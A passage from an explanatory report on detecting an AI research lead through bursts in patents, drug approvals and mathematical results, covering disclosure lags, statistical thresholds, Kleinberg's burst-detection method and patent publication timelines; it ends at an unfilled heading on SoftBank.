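# Bursts of patents, drug approvals and scientific breakthroughs as indicators of an AI research lead

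## What an AI research lead is and why its outputs might reveal it

An AI research lead is the ability of one company or state to make discoveries that its rivals cannot yet match, because it has better AI or more of it. Competitors, investors and governments have reasons to want to know whether anyone holds such a lead, but they cannot measure it directly. They see patents, drug approvals, scientific papers and new products, while the AI behind these results often stays inside the organisation that built it.

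Economists have inferred hidden inventiveness from visible results for decades, mostly using patents. Zvi Griliches surveyed that work in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990) and concluded that patent data, despite many difficulties, remain a unique resource for studying technical change. He also observed that questions about the competitive position of firms and countries tend to be about differences in inventiveness. Asking who leads in AI-driven research is a new version of the same question and has the same difficulties.

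On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a batch of new mathematical results and attributed them to an "internal frontier model" that it had not yet released. There were hundreds of results, and most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also included statistics on how many problems the company had attempted and an estimate that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is far more context than a patent or a drug approval provides. Even so, a mathematician could check every line of the proofs without learning what else the model had found, or what the unreleased models of OpenAI's rivals could do.

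Public knowledge of how companies develop and deploy their most advanced models is limited, particularly for systems used only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they use each model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what developers must make public about internal use. Benchmark scores are easier to find, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that they may not reflect how far AI has taken over research work. They would prefer companies to track measures such as how much of their research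 budget goes to capital and how their researchers spend their time. Until companies routinely publish such figures, research results are among the few things outsiders can count.

### Capability, discoveries and gains

An actor has a lead in AI capability if its systems do research tasks better than its rivals' systems, or if it can run many more systems than they can. It has a lead in discoveries if it has found things its rivals have not. An actor can be ahead in AI capability, discoveries, or wealth and power without being ahead in the others.

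Highly capable AI may produce few discoveries that appear in public records, because its owner will be tempted to use it for AI research, which produces better AI rather than medicines or patents. One researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described the financial incentive, saying that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries. Discoveries can also come from a narrow tool. Researchers have used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for biology, to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins (Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025), but an outsider would have been wrong to infer general superiority in research from that achievement.

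The same discoveries could make one actor dominant and leave another dependent on its suppliers, depending on what else each controls. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines how power might be distributed in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI designs better AI and progress accelerates. If better software alone drives the acceleration, the owners of existing chips and algorithms gain most, and power could collect in one country or even one company. If progress also needs new chip technology, companies in the semiconductor supply chain gain leverage, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter alongside the United States. If it needs more chip factories, it also depends on mining, construction and energy supply, and power is spread more widely.

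### From capability to public record

An actor combines AI capability with computing, data, laboratories and people to make discoveries, then decides which to disclose and in what form. Most disclosures go through review by a patent examiner, a drug regulator, journal referees or, for some mathematics, Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Those that pass become innovation outputs, meaning recorded results of research such as granted patents, approved drugs, published proofs or launched products. Revenue often comes last, as it does for a new medicine, but some inventions earn money earlier, while their owners keep them secret.

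Two quantities describe what happens between the discovery and the record. The disclosure lag is the time from making a discovery to its appearance in a public record. The disclosure share is the fraction of an actor's discoveries that the actor lets reach a given record, so the same company has one disclosure share for patents and another for scientific papers. With these, a simple relation links what outsiders see to what happened inside:

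**records seen = discoveries made earlier × disclosure share × share that survives testing**

The number of records that appear in year t is R(t) = D(t − L) × s × q, where D(t − L) is the number of discoveries the actor made L years earlier, L is the disclosure lag, s is the share of discoveries the actor discloses, and q is the share that survives testing.

Outsiders hope to notice a burst, which is a rise in an output well beyond what its past level and normal variation would produce. But an actor's research can surge without causing one. Suppose a company makes 100 discoveries a year and discloses half of them, and 40% of those disclosed survive testing. Its AI then improves, and it makes ten times as many discoveries but discloses only 5% of them. It still discloses 50 a year, and if the survival rate is unchanged, 20 of them survive testing, the same number as before.

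| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries made | 100 | 1,000 |
| Disclosure share | 50% | 5% |
| Discoveries disclosed | 50 | 50 |
| Share that survives testing | 40% | 40% |
| Records seen | 20 | 20 |
| Discoveries kept back | 50 | 950 |

The public record does not change, while the stock of undisclosed discoveries grows nineteen times as fast as before. Records can also rise without any change in research. A company that continues to make 100 discoveries a year can raise its records from 2 to 20 by disclosing 50% of its discoveries instead of 5%, which looks like a tenfold burst.

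More generally, the growth in records is the product of the growth in the three factors. An eightfold rise in records could equally come from an eightfold rise in discoveries or from a doubling of discoveries combined with a fourfold rise in disclosure. Changes at the testing stage can mislead in the same way. US patent grants fell in the 1970s, which looked like a decline in invention until Griliches traced it to tight budgets at the Patent Office.

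Patent studies give some idea of how much the disclosure share can vary. *Beyond Patents*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that not all inventions are patentable and not all innovations are patented. *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, an essay reviewing the evidence, cites surveys in which manufacturing firms report patenting about half of their new products and about a third of their new processes. It also reports that studies of innovation prize entrants or winners usually find matching patents for only 10–30% of the inventions, though a study from Japan found them for nearly all of the prize winners. The disclosure share for patents therefore varies severalfold between settings, perhaps by close to a factor of ten at the extremes. However, these figures compare different industries, countries and methods, so they do not show that a single company has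 ever cut its share tenfold in a year or two. A company that stopped patenting might also still reveal its work through papers or products.

The difficult case is an actor that discloses less because it has pulled ahead. People who have thought about advanced AI disagree about how likely this is and how much such an actor would have to hide.

### How visible should a lead be?

The case for a conspicuous surge comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue in the Forethought paper that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. Human research effort grows by around 4% a year. The effort AI systems could contribute grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold while the computing available to run it grows about 2.5 times. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI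 contributes only a small part of it. Once AI matches the total human contribution, which they think fairly likely within a decade or two, research as a whole grows at AI's rate.

Doubling research effort does not double progress. Their model, borrowed from the economics of growth, assumes that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out and that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In models of this family, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ × A^−β, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. A λ below 1 captures the duplication, and a positive β captures the growing difficulty. In their version, total research effort must rise about 600-fold over ten years, roughly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, it rises fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold over the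 decade.

Research needs experiments and equipment as well as thought, and some experiments, such as drug trials in humans, cannot be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and to allow for it they raise the increase in research effort they require tenfold, to 10,000-fold. They also argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could drive it even if medicine stood still, and that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments and often replace them with simulations. Their argument is weakest on the size of the allowance, which is a guess, and no amount of extra thinking makes up for the wait when a trial has to run for several years. Their prediction that progress will be uneven is better supported and more useful to an observer, who should expect a surge in proofs and software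 well before one in approved drugs. The forecast is also about the world as a whole, so if many actors can buy the same AI, recorded output will rise everywhere without anyone having a lead.

Others think the public might see very little for some months. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. It expects companies to keep capabilities secret for longer once they have AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* rates a wholly secret period of runaway AI progress as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible", since a company could fear rivals, public alarm or intervention by its own government. It also lists objections: training may depend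 on interaction with customers, employees may leak, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, huge data centres are hard to hide, and investors want to see users and revenue.

AI researchers tend to expect companies to restrict access to models capable of AI research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The most common reason given for keeping a model internal was that releasing it would help competitors, while the main reason against was money. One startup founder said the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". The sample is small (182 people received invitations), but companies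 do have to weigh competitive advantage against funding, and how they do so decides much of what outsiders will see.

Events since then suggest that companies can withhold a model without hiding that it exists. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Yet Charnock and colleagues record that, before any release, the company disclosed detailed benchmark results and a large advance in the model's hacking-related skills. In October, OpenAI published mathematical discoveries while keeping the model internal. Most of the debate about secrecy concerns access to models and knowledge of their capabilities. Someone who tracks innovation outputs also needs to know what the models have found, and a company may be open about capabilities but not discoveries,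 or the reverse. The dispute matters less than it seems for slow records, because a patent or a new medicine appears more than nine months after the discovery even when nobody is hiding anything.

Another group doubts that AI capabilities set the pace of AI's effects on society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI affects society. In medicine, their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. These trials are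 a bottleneck, a step that faster thinking does not speed up much. Kapoor and his colleagues do not treat this bottleneck as fixed, and they ask how drug testing could become faster.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, hundreds of checked proofs are good evidence that an AI is strong in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a promising drug target or run a research programme. It would also mean that a company could have a real lead, hide nothing, and still go years without an unusual number of approved medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect the same delay in medicine, as would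 anyone who believes in a secret surge, so the absence of unusual drug approvals is almost no help in deciding which of them is right.

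## Estimate when a lead would show and how large a jump would count

Before looking at any records, it is worth estimating when an AI research lead would start to show in them and how many extra patents, proofs or drugs would be too many to attribute to chance. Anyone who makes these estimates after seeing the data can easily choose ones that make an ordinary year look special.

### How long a lead takes to show

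Because of bottlenecks, AI that does research tasks ten times faster will rarely finish a whole project ten times sooner. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of the whole:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

Here s is the share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, and AI does four years of that work ten times faster, so s is one third and k is 10. The four years shrink to 0.4 and the other eight don't change, so the drug takes 8.4 years, a speed-up of only 1.43. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the eight years, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.5.

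Once k is large, making it larger hardly matters. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the example of AI that does a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole job then goes 1.235 times faster, and it can't go more than 1.25 times faster however large k gets. It also warns that real workflows are not serial, and that s changes if AI speeds up the checking and debugging too. An observer should therefore try several values of s.

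Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that the AI of the time could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They thought future systems might do cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical laboratory tasks up to 25 times faster. In the twelve-year example, raising k from 10 to 100 saves only about four more months. If robots also did two years of the remaining eight years of work 25 times faster, the total would fall to about 6.1 years, just over half the original time.

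Those upper figures are for single tasks in a hypothetical future, and the eight senior researchers the team consulted doubted that designing and running experiments would speed up so much. In one of the team's own examples, an automated protein-engineering project still took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by conventional methods. Its developers thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks at best, but they had not achieved this.

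Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but an organisation can also finish more projects each year by running many at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate. It handled 16 samples in parallel, so output could rise 40-fold without any single reaction going 40 times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which can take on more routine problems in the same time even when they cannot finish a given problem much sooner.

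The difference affects the shape of a burst as well as its timing. A hypothetical company starts five drug programmes a year, all of which succeed after twelve years. If programmes started from today take 8.4 years instead, the company still wins five approvals a year for the next 8.4 years. Then old and new programmes finish side by side, and it wins ten a year until year twelve, when it returns to five. Faster projects alone therefore produce a temporary increase, in this case 18 extra approvals.

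A lasting rise in output requires more projects under way at once. To win 50 approvals a year if each takes 8.4 years, the company would need 420 programmes running at any time, compared with 60 today. AI can propose the candidates at little expense, but each programme also needs patients, clinics and money. In mathematics, the same expansion takes little more than extra computing.

Suppose an actor's discovery rate rises tenfold today and it still discloses the same share of its discoveries. Assume a proof takes up to two months to appear in public, a software flaw one to six months, a patent application 18 to 24 months (patent offices usually wait 18 months before publishing), a product one to three years, and a drug 8.4 years. These numbers are rough illustrations, and an observer should replace them with better ones for the specific actor.

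| Record | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months | After 96 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | First extra proofs | Up to 10 times the old rate | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times |
| Software flaws | A few extra reports at most | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times |
| Patents | Old rate | Old rate | First extra applications | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times |
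| Products | Old rate | Old rate | First extra launches | Up to 10 times, if the actor can make and sell that many | Up to 10 times, with the same condition |
| Drugs | Old rate | Old rate | Old rate | Old rate | Old rate, with the first extra approvals due around month 101 |

Six months after the jump, an ordinary number of proofs is some evidence against a lead, but an ordinary number of patents or drug approvals isn't, because those take longer to appear. A burst of drug approvals in year nine would point to a lead that began more than eight years earlier, and rivals may have caught up since.

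Variation in the lag also makes a jump look more gradual. If some products take one year to launch and others three, a sudden tenfold rise in discoveries becomes a two-year climb in launches, which looks much more like ordinary growth. Calendar-year totals smooth the jump further, because one that first appears in October affects only three months of that year's count.

### How large a jump has to be

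To tell whether a rise is large enough to be a burst, an observer first needs a baseline, which is the average count over some earlier period, adjusted for any steady trend. The simplest model of normal variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly n events is e^(−μ) × μ^n / n!, and the standard deviation is the square root of μ.

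With 50 events a year, the standard deviation is about 7. A year so high that chance would produce it only once in a thousand years lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, which gives roughly 72 events. The exact Poisson calculation puts the threshold slightly higher, at 74. Small series need a much larger proportional jump:

| Average per year | Standard deviation | Count needed for a one-in-a-thousand year | Multiple of the average |
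|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 74 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 22.4 | about 570 | 1.1 |

Even the most productive drug companies have historically won only about one approval a year, so a company that tripled its output would not stand out in any single year. National totals are steadier, but they can hide a jump by one company. Suppose a company contributes 2.5 of a country's 50 events a year and then multiplies its output by ten. The national total rises to 72.5, just short of the threshold, while the company's own count rises to 25, well above its threshold of 10. An observer who suspects a particular actor should therefore count that actor's outputs separately.

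US drug approvals are a real series with an average close to 50. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 22 new drugs in 2016, followed by 46, 59, 48, 53, 50, 37, 54, 50 and 46 in the years to 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The average is 46.5 and the standard deviation is 10.4, compared with 6.8 for a Poisson series with the same average. Most of the excess comes from 2016. Such a Poisson series would produce a year of 22 or fewer about once in 20,000 years, and the other nine years vary slightly less than a Poisson series would.

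The gap is wider over a longer and slightly different period. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, counted an average of 45.0 approvals a year between mid-2012 and 2022, with a standard deviation of 11.9. Real series tend to vary more than the Poisson model predicts because the underlying rate changes and events affect one another. A pandemic, for example, can delay many projects at once. *A year in pharmacology*, an annual review of new drugs, attributes the 2022 dip (37 approvals) to trials and applications that companies did not complete during COVID-19.

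The usual remedy is to calculate the standard deviation from the series itself. If a series with an average of 50 has a standard deviation of 12, a one-in-a-thousand year would have around 90 events. That figure is rough, because ten or twenty years of data cannot show what the rarest years look like, but it is a better guide than 74.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of model. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October, a pace that would give about 60 for the year. Under the Poisson model, the chance of 60 or more approvals in a year is 1 in 30 if the baseline is the 2016–2025 average of 46.5, but 1 in 1,700 if it is the FDA's longer-run average of 38 a year since 2007. Approvals had risen well before 2026, so the recent average is the fairer comparison, and 2026 looks like a fairly ordinary good year.

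### Finding when a burst starts and ends

Yearly counts don't show when a burst starts and ends, and a burst may begin in March and last five months. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) presents a method that finds the start and end of a burst from the dates of the events. Because events cluster by chance, a method that reacts to every short gap between them will report dozens of tiny bursts and break long ones into pieces. Kleinberg's method limits this by penalizing each change in the estimated rate of events.

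1. List the gaps between consecutive events, and divide the number of gaps by the total time to get a base rate.
2. Define a ladder of faster rates, each a fixed multiple of the one below, such as double.
3. For each gap x and each rate α, calculate how badly the gap fits the rate. The cost is αx − ln α, which comes from the exponential distribution of gaps in a Poisson process.
4. Charge a fee for each step up the ladder, normally the natural logarithm of the number of gaps. Steps down are free.
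5. Find the sequence of rates with the lowest total cost. A standard algorithm does this by working through the gaps in order and keeping the cheapest route to each rate.
6. Call any unbroken stretch above the base rate a burst. Stretches at still higher rates form shorter, more intense bursts inside it.

Suppose a record has 200 gaps between events over four years, and the method can choose between only two rates, 50 and 100 events a year. The penalty for moving to the higher rate is ln 200, or about 5.3. While events arrive at exactly 100 a year, each event assigned to the higher rate offsets ln 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19, of that penalty. Offsetting all of it takes 28 events, so the doubling must last about three and a half months before the method counts it as a burst. A bigger jump would count as a burst sooner.

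Kleinberg tried this on more than four years of his own email. Messages that named a large grant programme formed nested bursts around the deadlines for letters of intent and preliminary proposals, although the method used only the messages' arrival times.

The gap method fails when many items arrive together, because the gaps between them are zero. For conference papers, which appear in batches, Kleinberg used the fraction of each batch that contains a given word. The base rate is the fraction across all batches, the higher rates are multiples of it, and the binomial distribution replaces the exponential. This version suits patents, which offices publish in regular batches. An observer can track one company's share of each batch, which won't change if every company's patents rise equally.

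Neither version gives a false-alarm rate. The method ranks bursts by how much better a higher rate fits the data than the base rate does, and the analyst chooses both the set of possible rates and the penalty for moving to a higher one. The method calculates the base rate from the whole record, including the burst, so a rise that lasts for years also raises the rate it is compared with. An observer looking for a lasting jump should calculate the base rate from earlier data only.

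### Bursts that come from the counting

A striking period is easy to find if the observer chooses the window after seeing the data. The FDA approved nine new drugs in September 2026, compared with an average of just under four a month. Under the Poisson model, the chance of nine or more approvals in a month chosen in advance is below 2%, but the chance that at least one month in a year reaches nine is about 20%. The chance of finding a similarly unusual period is higher still if the window can start on any day and run for any length.

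Searching many series has the same effect. An observer who follows 200 companies across five records has 1,000 series. With a one-in-a-thousand threshold, an average of one series a year will cross it by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable chance of error by the number of series. To keep the overall risk at one in a thousand across 100 series, each must pass a one-in-100,000 test, which raises the Poisson threshold for a 50-a-year series from 74 to 84. A tenfold jump in that series would easily pass. A company that normally produces one or two items a year could miss the stricter threshold even after a real improvement.

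Changes in rules or definitions can produce a burst large enough to pass any of these tests. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law let it charge companies for reviews to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Each month that a regulator cuts from its review time brings forward a month's worth of approvals, but only once. The FDA has begun a voucher scheme that aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 for selected companies. If it did this for every application at once, about nine months' worth of extra approvals would fall in the same year, raising the total from a normal 47 to about 82 without any additional research.

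Mixing definitions can exaggerate a jump. The FDA's drug centre lists 37 approvals for 2022 and 54 for 2023, but *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 45 and 72 American approvals for the same years. Comparing the drug centre's 2022 figure with the paper's 2023 figure would make approvals appear to have almost doubled. They rose by 46% under the drug centre's definition and 60% under the paper's. Spelling can also create a burst. When Kleinberg ranked the words in database conference titles, "data" and "base" came out as bursts in the late 1970s, largely because people then often wrote "database" as two words.

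Of these problems, batch releases are the most likely to affect AI companies, which can publish whenever they choose. A company that solves 25 problems a month but publishes once a year will release 300 results on one day, which can look like a sudden jump in productivity. Its actual rate is the number of results divided by the time over which they accumulated. Outsiders who don't know that time can only estimate a range for the rate. The 300 results might be one month's work or a year's, a twelvefold difference. The same uncertainty applies to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, unless their discovery dates are known.

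Batches also raise the threshold for later years. Suppose a company publishes an average of 50 results a year, always in groups of ten that appear at random times. It releases five groups in an average year, and chance alone would produce as many as 14 about once in a thousand years. A surprising year would therefore need 140 results, compared with 74 if the results were independent. Because the groups are the independent events, the observer should count them first and then check whether they are getting larger.

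## Read patent filings

A patent application describes an invention in technical detail, gives exact dates and usually names an owner, so an observer can learn more from it than from most other public records. But the details become public late, and a company with a stock of unpatented ideas can file ten times as many applications simply by choosing to. Patent filings have surged several times in the past half-century, and economists who studied those surges found that the causes included legal strategy and government subsidies as well as better research.

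### From first filing to grant

Suppose a company's AI designs a new battery electrolyte, and the company files a provisional patent application in the United States on 1 March 2026. This inexpensive placeholder lapses after twelve months, and the patent office neither examines nor publishes it. It gives the company a priority date, the date of the first filing for an invention. Nothing a rival publishes or files after that date can normally count against the patent.

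To keep that date, the company has to file a full application by 1 March 2027. The same deadline applies to foreign filings, which it can make country by country or through a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). No office grants a worldwide patent, but a PCT application usually gives the company until 30 months after the priority date to choose countries and pay the fees in each.

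Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the priority date, and examination takes longer. In February 2026, US applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final outcome, according to testimony by the patent office's director, John Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. At that pace, the electrolyte's history would look like this:

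| Date | Months after priority date | Step | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 0 | Provisional application | Nothing |
| 1 March 2027 | 12 | Full US application and PCT application | Nothing |
| 1 September 2027 | 18 | Publication | The description, the inventors and usually the owner |
| 1 September 2028 | 30 | Company chooses countries | Where it will pay for protection |
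| January 2029 | 34 | US examiner's first response | The examiner's objections |
| June 2029 | 40 | US grant | The final legal claims |

In early December 2026, the newest routine publications therefore have priority dates around June 2025. An invention an AI made in October 2026 will normally appear in April 2028 at the earliest, unless its owner asks for early publication or is granted a patent very quickly.

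Grant dates are less useful than filing dates, because they also depend on how examiners spend their time. The US office cut its backlog of unexamined applications from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 that September, and it aimed to remove another 100,000 within a year. Like faster drug reviews, clearing a backlog can produce a temporary burst. Publication dates can also mislead, because an owner can file a continuation, which makes new claims about an invention already described and keeps the original priority date. The 18-month wait before publication has usually passed by then, so the office publishes the continuation soon after filing. A hundred applications published in 2027 could therefore all describe discoveries from 2020. Grouping applications by their earliest priority date avoids this problem.

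An owner can also delay publication further by letting a provisional application lapse and filing again, though this gives it a later priority date. In the United States, it can ask the patent office not to publish before grant, provided it does not seek a patent in any country that publishes at 18 months. If the electrolyte's owner did this, outsiders would first see the invention in June 2029, and if the office refused the patent, they might never see it. A government can also block publication with a secrecy order, which a later section covers along with other ways of withholding inventions.

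Few applicants use the American opt-out. Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde (2015), in *Disclosing Patents' Secrets*, found that owners had chosen it for fewer than a tenth of US patents, and for roughly 15% of those with no foreign counterpart. Owners were, if anything, less likely to choose it for their more important inventions. Those are averages across all applicants, and an applicant with an unusual lead might behave differently. But a patent that the office never published before grant has no earlier publication number, so an observer can work out a company's opt-out rate a few years later and see whether it rose.

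### Choosing what to count

The simplest and quickest measure is the number of applications. Patent offices publish their totals within weeks or months, though without naming the applicants. Two careful counts can still disagree about whether filings rose or fell. Squires reported that new US filings rose 2% in the fiscal year to September 2025, to 475,233. Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) reports that the patent data company IFI CLAIMS found a 9% fall in calendar year 2025, to the lowest level since 2019. The counts probably differ because outside databases can count applications only after publication. Most of those published in 2025 had priority dates between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

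Raw patent counts also include an invention more than once if its owner files in several countries. Analysts avoid this by counting patent families, which group all the filings for one invention. They often count only families with filings in at least two countries or regions, because owners rarely pay foreign fees and translation costs for weak ideas.

The choice of measure changes the national rankings. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, reports in *Patents highlights* that applicants from China accounted for nearly 70% of the world's patent families in 2022. But 96.7% of Chinese families in 2020–22 involved a single office. The United States led in foreign-oriented families, with 20.6% of the world total in 2020–21, ahead of Japan with 18% and China with 12.4%. This measure favors small countries, whose inventors need foreign markets more. Over 70% of Dutch,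 Swedish and Swiss families cover at least two offices, more than twenty times the Chinese share, but that doesn't mean the inventions are twenty times as good. Family data can also take up to three years to become complete.

Citations indicate quality better than simple patent counts do, because later patents cite the earlier work they build on. Manuel Trajtenberg (1990) compared patents on CT scanners with estimates of what the scanners were worth to patients and hospitals. Simple counts correlated with companies' research spending, while counts weighted by citations correlated with the value of the results, which is close to what someone looking for a research lead wants to know. But patents take years to collect citations, and citation rates differ between fields, so an analyst should compare patents only with others of the same age and field.

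The most ambitious alternative uses the text of the patents. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy (2021) searched about nine million US patents, going back to 1840, for those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

1. Weight each term in a patent by how often the patent uses it, multiplied by how rare it was in earlier patents. The rarity weight is ln(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of earlier patents and n is the number of those that contain the term.
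2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of patents from their weighted terms, on a scale from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).
3. Add up the patent's similarity to all patents from the previous five years. This is its backward similarity.
4. Add up its similarity to all patents from the following ten years. This is its forward similarity.
5. Divide forward by backward similarity, adjust for the average in that year, and call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs.

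If there are a million earlier patents, a term that occurs in nine of them has a weight of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, while a term that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. The weights use only earlier patents because a word like "transistor" is common across the whole history of patents, and a weight from the full collection would hide how unusual it was when the first transistor patents used it. Famous historical patents tend to score well on the measure, and patents with high scores tend to collect more citations.

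The measure needs ten years of later patents, so it is almost useless as an early warning. A patent from 2026 gets its full score in the late 2030s. Its backward similarity is available as soon as it is published, but a low value shows only that the patent is unusual, and a nonsensical application can also score low. An analyst could shorten the forward window to a year or two and accept more noise. Mass-produced applications could also distort the score, because thousands of similarly worded filings from one company would raise the forward similarity of any patent they resembled. It would be sensible to leave out later patents from the same owner.

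| Measure | When it becomes useful | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Within months for a whole office, after 18 months for one company | Cheap filings, continuations, one invention filed in several countries |
| International families | 18 months to three years or more | Size of the home market, patent budgets |
| Citations | After several years | Differences between fields, age of the patent |
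| Text-based breakthroughs | About ten years after filing | Changes in vocabulary, mass-produced applications |

### The surge in generative AI patents

In July 2026, WIPO reported a burst that would pass any of the statistical tests in the previous section. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts published patent families on generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. The count rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Inventors based in China accounted for over 43,000 of the families published in 2024 and 2025, more than in the whole previous decade. WIPO links the surge to research that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, allowing for the usual 18-month delay before patent applications are published.

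China's 43,000 families are about 76% of the two-year total, only a little above its share of patent families on all subjects in 2022. China's inventors file most of the world's generative AI patents mainly because they file most of the world's patents. The number of generative AI families from China grew by 64% a year between 2023 and 2025, the same rate as the world total, so the surge barely changed China's share. The number from US-based inventors started much lower and grew faster, by 92% a year.

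| Generative AI families published | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7 times |
| World, published in two or more jurisdictions | 1,931 | 3,297 | 1.7 times |
| US-based inventors | About 1,185 | About 4,380 | 3.7 times |
| Japan-based inventors | 398 | 3,835 | 9.6 times |
| Japan-based inventors, without SoftBank | About 400 | About 860 | 2.2 times |

International families grew much more slowly than the total, and their share of it fell from about 14% in 2023 to about 9% in 2025. Some of the gap will close, because many owners file at home first and abroad later. The rest is consistent with the additional applications being less valuable on average than the earlier ones.

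Applicants filed about 275,900 international (PCT) applications on all subjects in 2025, only 0.7% more than the year before, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). Filings from China rose 5.3% and filings from the United States fell 3%. Generative AI is too small a field to move the total, since its 3,297 international families equal only about 1% of the PCT applications published that year. The total is better evidence of AI's effect on invention in general, and up to 2025 it shows no sign of a large effect. Published applications fell 3.9% in biotechnology and rose 6.1% in semiconductors. However, most of these inventions date from 2024 or earlier, and companies with fixed patent budgets may file the same number of applications each year regardless of how much they invent.

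A more basic limitation is that WIPO's generative AI figures count patents *about* generative AI, whereas an AI research lead would produce inventions made *with* AI, in any field. If an AI designs a better electrolyte, the patent belongs under batteries. The generative AI count would instead include a method for using a chatbot to manage office rotas, even if a person thought of it without AI. The part of WIPO's count closest to scientific discovery covers molecules, genes and proteins. It fell from 523 patent families in 2023 to 397 in 2024, then rose to 766 in 2025, only 2% of that year's total.

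Patent counts also depend on how the field is defined. WIPO counted more than 435,000 patent families published in 2025 on AI of all kinds, over eleven times its figure for generative AI. The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) uses a patent class for AI's core techniques and reports 101,459 applications filed in China in 2023, compared with 19,336 in the United States. In 2014 the Chinese figure was less than half the American one. Some of the growth in patents on large language models, from 881 families in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025, may be relabelling. WIPO suspects that applicants now write "large language model" where they used to write "autoregressive model".

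#### How SoftBank came first

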